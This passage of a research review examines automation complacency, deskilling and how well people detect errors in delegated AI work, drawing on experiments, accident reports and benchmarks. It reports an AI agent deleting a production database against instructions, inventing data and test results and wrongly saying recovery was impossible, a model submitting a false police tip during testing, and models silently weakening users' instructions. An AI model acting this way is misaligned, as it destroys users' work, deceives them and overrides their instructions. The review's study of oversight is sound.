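By the early 2010s, researchers had run enough of these experiments to look for a general pattern. Many expected more automation to improve performance while it worked but make things worse when it failed. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis, by largely the same group, of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of a task or takes over later stages, such as choosing and acting.

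The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if every increase in automation raised the outcome and −1 if every increase lowered it.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
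|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the costs is much weaker than the evidence for the benefits. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, neither the drop in performance after a breakdown nor the loss of situation awareness would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Results also varied between experiments, and in two of them situation awareness was better with more automation.

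The researchers also concluded that the danger begins when automation goes from analyzing information to choosing actions as well. In experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If this is right, users could let an assistant gather and compare policies with little risk, but would lose much more by letting it choose one. However, only two of the six experiments in this comparison seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin research group of two of the researchers who did the meta-analysis. The ship and navigation experiments make the conclusion plausible, but two experiments can't establish a figure as precise as −0.90.

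Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect of automation on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through procedures by hand or with three degrees of computer support, and dealt with a valve that failed to close. More automation neither worsened their handling of the fault nor reduced their workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction.

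Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether results from simple tasks can predict how people perform in complex systems. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they think complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not in degree.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. The valve failed, but the computer that guided the crew through the procedures kept working, and it would be unsurprising if a better guide helped people handle a broken valve. They also criticized the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were, because an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

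They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure performance in routine conditions, that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their skeptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve seems decisive on whether users notice an assistant's mistakes. The crews were in a similar position to a user whose assistant helps them deal with an insurer's mistake, and more capable help may well be better there. But we can learn little from the crews about what happens when the assistant itself buys the wrong policy. The missing routine measure matters less, because everyone in this dispute accepts that automation helps when it works.

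Jamieson and Skraaning have a stronger case when they warn against applying the results of student experiments to nuclear operators. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and leave open how far the effect extends to such operators. This gap matters less for predictions about household users. Someone who has delegated their insurance to an AI assistant is closer to the students, in that they have no license, crew or regular simulator training.

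Commercial cars with partial automation also make ordinary people monitors. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings on driving as mixed. Some studies found that the automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. The disagreement has therefore continued in research on driving.

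### From minutes at a screen to weeks of office work

Mistakes were harder to notice in these experiments than they would be for the user of an assistant. In the flight simulation, a malfunction vanished after ten seconds, so anyone looking elsewhere lost the chance to notice it. An insurance policy stays in its folder all year, so a user who misses the exclusion on Monday can still find it on Friday. The detection rate of under 40 percent is therefore not a good estimate of how many mistakes users would catch if they sat down to check their assistant's work.

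Other features made the participants' job easier. Kessel and Wickens showed their students what the changes in control looked like before testing them, and a participant watching a gauge knew that the needle should stay near the center. Because the researchers had taught participants what correct behavior looked like, most of the remaining difficulty was in looking at the right moment or reacting quickly. These experiments were not designed to test people who lack that knowledge, such as a user who does not know that flood cover matters. The results are probably too optimistic about mistakes of that kind, however much time the user has.

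The experiments also had far more failures than a good assistant would produce. Even the more reliable automation in the complacency experiment left two malfunctions every ten minutes for people to find, so those who looked could learn that looking was worthwhile. A user who checks a good assistant's work every week may find nothing for months, and gets no such encouragement. The single-failure experiment is closer to this situation, but a half-hour session can't build as much trust as eight months of correctly paid bills.

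Findings that don't depend on split-second timing are the most likely to apply to longer-term delegation. Other work competes for attention over a month as it does over ten minutes. Entering readings helped the maritime students because it made them engage with the problem, and there is no obvious reason it would stop helping when people have more time. These are extrapolations, since the experiments did not follow people through weeks of delegated work.

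Participants also could not learn when the automation was likely to fail. In the complacency experiment, malfunctions came at unpredictable times and were spread evenly over the four gauges, so watching one gauge more closely would not have helped. An AI assistant's mistakes are probably less random. A user who has noticed that their assistant prioritizes price can read every insurance renewal closely and skim the hotel confirmations, and may catch more of the serious mistakes than someone who gives every document the same brief look.

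## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators reconstruct what people did during hours or days of ordinary work, whereas people in monitoring experiments know that a researcher is watching and that the session will end soon. Accident reports can also show in detail what evidence the people in charge had and how they interpreted it.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed they were 17 nautical miles farther east. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in detail in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

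The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna began to come loose, and some twenty minutes later the receiver permanently lost the satellite signal. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading since the last known point. These estimates did not account for the wind and current that were pushing the ship to the west-southwest.

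The receiver chirped for one second and from then on displayed the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. It stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed it to read that mark. The manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions or none at all. The autopilot therefore accepted the estimates and drew the ship on the radar map where it was supposed to be, while the real ship drifted off course by about half a mile an hour.

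The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, although in its own timeline the ship grounded about 33.5 hours after the signal was first lost. Three officers took turns on watch during that time, and the captain regularly called or visited the bridge. They had at least seven ways to discover the error.

| Check | Where its information came from | Why it did not reveal the error |
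|---|---|---|
| Plotting the position on a chart every hour | The GPS receiver | The officers copied the wrong coordinates, so the chart agreed with the screen |
| Automatic position alarm | The GPS receiver and the autopilot's own dead reckoning | Both used the same speed and heading, so they agreed |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system with stations on land | An independent signal | The officers treated it as a backup and did not compare it systematically |
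| Depth alarm | An echo sounder | It was still at its harbor setting of 0 meters instead of the usual 3 |
| First buoy of the traffic lane | Radar | A different buoy appeared at the expected time and place |
| Second buoy | Radar and eyesight | It never appeared, but the officer on watch told the master that he had seen it |
| Lookouts | Eyesight | They reported unexpected lights and discolored water, and the officer took no action |

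The first two checks could not have caught the error however often the crew used them. Plotting every ten minutes would only have produced more incorrect positions. A user makes a similar check when they compare an assistant's monthly summary with a spreadsheet the same assistant keeps.

The plotting did give the officers a chance to see the receiver's warning, since they read coordinates off the same small screen about thirty times during the voyage. They testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant but had not seen them, much like Bainbridge's operators, who could log numbers without taking them in.

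Loran-C was working and showed the correct position where the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found a difference of about one mile. His account is hard to believe, because around 7 p.m. the ship passed a buoy some 15 miles from the one on its route. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. It also estimated that the depth alarm, at its usual setting, might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

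The mistake about the first buoy is more understandable. The chief officer knew when and where the buoy should appear, and a radar target appeared as expected. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck, but the glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. Because the map showed the ship on course, he saw no need to confirm it further. When the second buoy did not appear, the second officer, who had taken over the watch, assumed that the radar had missed it. Because he had "checked the GPS and was on track," he told the master that he had seen the buoy.

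The master had asked about the buoys to check that the ship was following its route. The second officer's answer sounded like an independent observation, but it only repeated the GPS position. The master also looked at the chart and the radar map, and both matched the answer.

At about 10:20 p.m. the ship suddenly veered. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar at a longer range than the one in use, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck before the helmsman could respond. The master understood that something was badly wrong as soon as he looked at the longer-range radar, so a lack of seamanship does not explain why he had missed it for so long.

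The officers' past experience with the equipment probably misled them. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, apart from short interruptions when the radar map jumped around and a loud alarm usually sounded. The officers had learned to recognize GPS trouble by these signs, but this time the map was steady and the alarm was silent. The NTSB thinks they probably did not know that the alarm would not sound for this kind of GPS trouble.

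Some of the warnings seem more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. About an hour and forty minutes before the grounding, fishermen who had seen the ship in an unusual place called a cruise ship by radio. However, they gave a position 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was, and their call did not sound urgent. The NTSB considers it reasonable that he did not answer. His failure to report the missing buoy is harder to excuse, because the master's standing orders required him to report it.

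### The Uber test car in Tempe

The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. On the evening of March 18, 2018, it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an Uber car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it hit a woman. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 meters away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was imminent, and relied on the operator to step in. A camera inside the car shows the operator looking down toward the center console, where she had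 put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It describes the actual operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. That label seems fair because Uber's system was still under development, its failures were foreseeable, and she clearly looked away from the road for too long at 45 miles per hour.

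More attention to the road might have saved the pedestrian. The Royal Majesty's officers, however, already looked at their instruments regularly, and studying the map more closely would not have saved the ship. They needed to compare their instruments with an independent source. A user who carefully reads every summary from an assistant also needs an independent source to compare the summaries with.

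The NTSB blamed Uber as well as the operator. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had supervised its operators poorly. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's systems available again during automated driving, which added a safeguard that worked even if the operator was looking at a phone.

### What incident statistics leave out

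Single accidents cannot show how common these problems are, so Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1994) examined reports that flight crews and others had voluntarily submitted to a US aviation safety database. Among the incidents in which the researchers suspected people had relied too much on automation, 77 percent involved a probable failure of vigilance.

This percentage is a poor measure of how often pilots fail to monitor their instruments, because it covers only incidents in which something had gone wrong and over-reliance already seemed likely. It may also be partly circular, since an analyst who reads that a pilot trusted an autopilot and missed its error has reason to suspect both over-reliance and poor vigilance. Poor vigilance is also a broad label. It could cover both the officers who kept copying GPS coordinates and the operator who looked at her phone, though they would need different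 remedies.

Investigators rarely study journeys on which nothing happened. Suppose officers had failed to cross-check their position before 90 percent of groundings. If officers also fail to cross-check on 90 percent of safe voyages, the first figure is no evidence that skipping the check makes a grounding more likely. The Royal Majesty's crews had normally steered by GPS for three years before the cable came loose. An accident report can still explain why a particular check failed, since anyone can verify that two estimates based on the same speed and heading will agree, but it cannot show how much risk a crew takes by relying on such a check.

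Published cases probably understate how long silent errors usually last, because they exclude errors that nobody found. A grounded ship gets noticed, but a ship that drifts off course over deep water and then gets its signal back may never appear in any report.

### Two mistakes by AI agents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming tools company, and posting about it on X. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, it deleted the application's production database, which held live records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin noticed the loss himself, apparently within a day, when he found the database empty. When he questioned the agent, it confirmed that it had run a destructive command without permission.

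An empty database is easy to notice, and Lemkin was working with the agent daily, so his quick discovery is weak evidence of how well users notice mistakes under full delegation. He also reported that the agent had produced invented data and misleading test results, which are closer to silent errors because they could pass for finished work. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. As in the Royal Majesty case, the user needed a test that did not rely on the system that had failed.

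Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. Lemkin's posts are one customer's account of a dramatic failure, and customers who had no such failure had less reason to post.

The second case went unnoticed for much longer. On July 18, 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

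Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of its instructions. The instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions." Whoever wrote them had considered several kinds of harm but apparently not this one. The user who never told their assistant to keep the flood cover made the same kind of omission.

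Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nine days later, on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

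*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. The tip had little impact partly because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective wasted time on it. But the spam filter also made a complaint to Anthropic less likely. If a detective had followed up the tip and found it to be false, the police might have traced it to the company within days.

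The logs had contained the evidence since July. Anyone who read them with the web page open could have seen that the model had invented a witness, even without knowing anything about police work. The police found the tip in their website's records once they knew what to look for. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

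## Studies of skill loss after delegation

Many mistakes, unlike the false police tip, are visible only to someone who knows the work, and people who delegate may know less about it each year. Researchers have studied this loss in pilots, doctors and programmers, mostly by taking the machine away and seeing how they manage.

The word "deskilling" often covers three different reasons why people lack the knowledge to judge a task. Someone who did their own tax returns for fifteen years before handing them to an assistant may forget how depreciation works. Someone who has used an assistant since their first job may never have learned it. A third person may understand depreciation but not know that the assistant sold their old van in March. They lack only current information and could get it from a good record in minutes, while the other two would need practice or teaching.

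### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. In the simulator, they flew with and without various automatic systems, alongside a copilot who carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

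The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer. Yet when the pilots flew toward the airport without either aid, they left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities.

The pilots did much worse at the mental work of navigation. Without the flight management computer, they had to track their progress on charts and with radio beacons, which none of them still practiced. All but one could tune a beacon, so nearly all of them remembered how to use the equipment. But four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it, and seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error.

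Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind the true altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator off by some degrees | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
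| False airspeed on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases, which is encouraging for users who fear that they will stop noticing mistakes. However, the pilots had just filled in a questionnaire that asked about puzzling instrument readings, which may have put them on guard, and the strange readings were right in front of them. They also often did not work out what the problem was or deal with it in time. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not cross-checked it.

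The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they inferred a loss of skill rather than measuring it. Some of these pilots may always have been mediocre navigators. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, provides better evidence of loss. It trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots also kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and ability to track the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot still sits in the cockpit and can follow what the computer does.

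Following the flight while the computer is flying may help pilots keep their navigation skills. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the Boeing 747 pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had stopped following the route when the computer was flying, and so lost practice. But easily distracted people may navigate badly whatever their habits. If the researchers are right, a user who thinks through an assistant's choices could keep some of the skill without doing the work, though full delegation gives users few occasions to think about those choices.

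### Endoscopists before and after AI

A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the large bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) reports on four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, doctors there did colonoscopies with or without the tool depending on the day.

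The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked in both periods. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

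This study has a before-and-after measurement, which the pilot study lacked, but it has no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. Anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have caused the drop. The researchers did not know how long the doctors had spent looking, so they couldn't check whether examinations had become more hurried.

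The patients also differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for every difference, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further published objections, including that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly. This objection is weak because adenomas per examination fell by about 20 percent, much like the main measure, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed even a large change.

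The detection rate in examinations *with* AI is harder to reconcile with the deskilling explanation. It was 25.3 percent, below the 28.4 percent that the doctors had achieved before they had any help. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload had made adenomas less likely to be found. Budzyń and colleagues favor the first explanation, but the second seems at least as likely.

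Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill these doctors had practiced for an average of 27 years. They may instead have searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for the tool's markers. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors shift their attention to other parts, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the tool fails. In a published reply, Budzyń and two coauthors describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

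A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. The margin of error allows for a modest decline but, if the two measures are comparable, not one as large as the Polish estimate. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but afterwards they were not clearly better or worse than at the start.

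Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the tool for good, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm might therefore be temporary. The findings may also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors paid the tool little attention and so delegated almost nothing to it. The tool did not improve their results even while it was on.

Both studies try to measure the loss of a skill people already had. The evidence is thinner for trainees, who are still acquiring the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomized trials, calls the effect of training with AI on later unaided work the priority question for future research.

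### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who had not yet learned the skill being tested. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship program. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All of them had instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

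The group with AI scored 50 percent on average and the group without it 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, but they offer a plausible explanation for the difference. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

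The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
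| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who had the assistant write all the code finished first but learned little. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix their code took the longest and learned even less, so spending more time on the task did not by itself improve learning. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

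These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the assistant, so the two people who scored 86 percent may already have been more curious or capable. The randomized comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but not that the people who delegated everything would have learned more by asking follow-up questions.

The AI group's lower scores show that it learned less, not that it lost a skill, because nobody in this trial knew Trio beforehand. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that people who practiced with AI can do worse than people who practiced without it and still know more than when they started. The result is relevant to a user who delegates buying insurance before ever having bought any, but it is weak evidence of how delegation affects someone who has bought it for twenty years.

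Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do the whole job to reduce learning further, because their users don't even have to come up with questions. That seems likely, but Shen and Tamkin's trial used a chat assistant and lasted about an hour.

### Later trials and null results

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill that most adults already have. In the largest trial, the researchers analyzed results from 585 people who worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI chatbot that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone.

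In an earlier trial, the same researchers found a much larger gap, 57 percent against 74. But they excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. In the later trial, they screened people with a test before the AI session, so the smaller gap is more reliable.

People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The two groups started at about the same level, though people chose for themselves how to use the AI. It is unlikely that anyone forgot fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI users had probably missed a chance to warm up, or had less patience for working things out once the AI was no longer there to give them answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles,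 in which people who requested AI help did worse after losing it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice website from 2018 to 2025. Those whose records showed stronger signs of AI replacing practice improved more slowly, except among people on the rosters of elite competitions. One explanation is that qualifying for these competitions takes real skill, which screens out people who let AI practice for them. The study is observational, so it's also possible that the slower improvement came first and discouraged programmers then turned to AI.

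Other experiments found no harm. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports that beginners who learned programming with an AI code generator did slightly better on a test a week later than those who learned without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. The beginners who used AI had to modify code by hand during training, which may have given them the practice that Shen and Tamkin's full delegators skipped. In a 2024 decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues, cited by Trattner, AI help improved results while it lasted and had no detectable effect on skill afterwards.

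### From doing the work to judging it

Nearly all of these studies measure how well people do a task alone, but people who delegate have to judge the assistant's work. Someone who can no longer prepare a tax return may still notice that a refund is far too large. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer to testing this ability, and other experiments have examined whether more proficient programmers catch more defects in AI-written code.

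Of these studies, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people still notice mistakes after repeated AI use. For a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed their answers with an AI system. They were more accurate with its help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start. Trattner points out that the experiment had no group that worked without AI for the whole month, so boredom or other changes over time could explain the decline. The fake items also did not come from the AI system, and the participants knew to look for them.

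In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), beginners built a course-enrollment app with AI. The researchers then withdrew the AI, planted a fault in the code, and gave participants half an hour to find out why "ghost courses" were appearing. Because participants knew there was a fault, this tests only whether people can diagnose one in work they delegated. A user who has just received a tidy monthly summary would first have to notice that something was wrong.

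None of these studies measures how people's knowledge of facts goes out of date. Every patient is new to an endoscopist, and the programmers' quiz covered a library that didn't change. Casner's pilots lost track of their position, but this happened within minutes and while they were doing the navigation themselves. A household could lose track of its insurance over a year without anyone's skill declining.

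None of these studies tests whether people notice an assistant's mistakes after months of full delegation. They therefore don't directly support the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that the design of AI agents causes their overseers' skills to waste away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that the datasets of ordinary AI use with millions of observations contain no learning outcomes, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. To test the claim directly, researchers could randomly assign people to delegate a real task or keep doing it themselves, then put the same errors into both groups' paperwork six months later without telling them to look for mistakes.

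## Experiments on people checking AI agents' work

In some recent experiments, participants check work that an AI agent has just done, which puts them closer to the position of a user who delegates. How well they do depends partly on what kind of mistakes agents make. Researchers at Microsoft have measured those mistakes separately, without human checkers.

### Damage to delegated documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulates a user who has an AI model edit the same document repeatedly without checking the results. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. Grading such edits would normally require an expert or a reference answer for each one, so the benchmark uses only edits that a second instruction can reverse.

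In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage. If s is the original and ŝ is the version that comes back, the score is

sim(s, ŝ)

which is 1 when the content is the same and falls toward 0 as more of it is lost or wrong. The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each kind of document, so that only changes in meaning count. Turning 200 g of butter into 0.2 kg costs a recipe nothing, but turning it into 800 g lowers the score. They then chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits in all, with each trip starting from the result of the last.

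They tested 19 models. These are the results for the best three, with scores in percent.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |

On average, these three lost a quarter of the score over 20 edits. About 80 percent of all the damage came from large failures, shown in the last column, which are single round trips that lost at least 10 points. Most other round trips left the document almost intact.

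This pattern is a problem for a user who checks carefully at first and then relaxes. After the first round trip, only 7 to 14 percent of runs with these three models had a large failure, so most users who inspected the early edits would have found little wrong. Early results were also a poor guide to which model to trust. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1) but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

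The better models also made mistakes that are probably harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas most of the damage from the best ones was content that was still there but wrong. Someone who knows that a ledger has 200 entries can notice that 30 are missing, but would have to compare it with the original to notice that one amount has changed.

The benchmark's headline figure is hard to apply to real work for two reasons. It includes any damage done by the merge, which a user who only wants the ledger split would never request. The simulation also had no user who might have stopped the run after the first bad result. On the other hand, the documents were short, and scores were lower for longer ones. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but only 59.9 with documents ten times as long.

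Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers wrote after the paper attracted attention, calls the benchmark a stress test. The benchmark does not measure whether the models completed their tasks, whether users were satisfied or how capable the models are overall. The notes give a range of 19 to 34 percent damage for strong models, which matches the results of the five best models in the paper, and less than 1 percent for Python code. They also say that commercial products can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialized tools. The researchers tested four models with basic tools for reading, writing and running code, and all four did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Microsoft cautions, however, that this simple setup does not represent a well-built product.

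Nobody appears to have published a rerun with models released since the spring of 2026. Newer models probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models on this benchmark rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. Other tests suggest the problem remains. *WordEval* (2026) examines eight agent systems that edit documents in Word. Many still struggled with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several in one document. The test documents are artificial, so the scores don't show how often agents make mistakes in ordinary office work.

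An assistant can also produce a tidy document that departs from what the user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models, including some of the newest, 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. He counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the other 13 models together. On legal requests, the two Claude models reached 70.8 percent.

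The exact rates depend on what counts as a change to the instructions, which is partly a matter of judgment. But a silent change of this kind resembles the insurance example. When AlShikh objected to 65 of the changes by the Claude models, the model's reply acknowledged in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. Asking the assistant can therefore reveal a change, but a user who has noticed nothing odd has little reason to ask.

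### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's work is wrong. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. For each task, the agent wrote one function (a piece of code that does a single job) directly into the file. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen a brief that listed all the requirements.

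They also had to run automatic checks and could submit the work only once it passed. The researchers had told them that these checks covered basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

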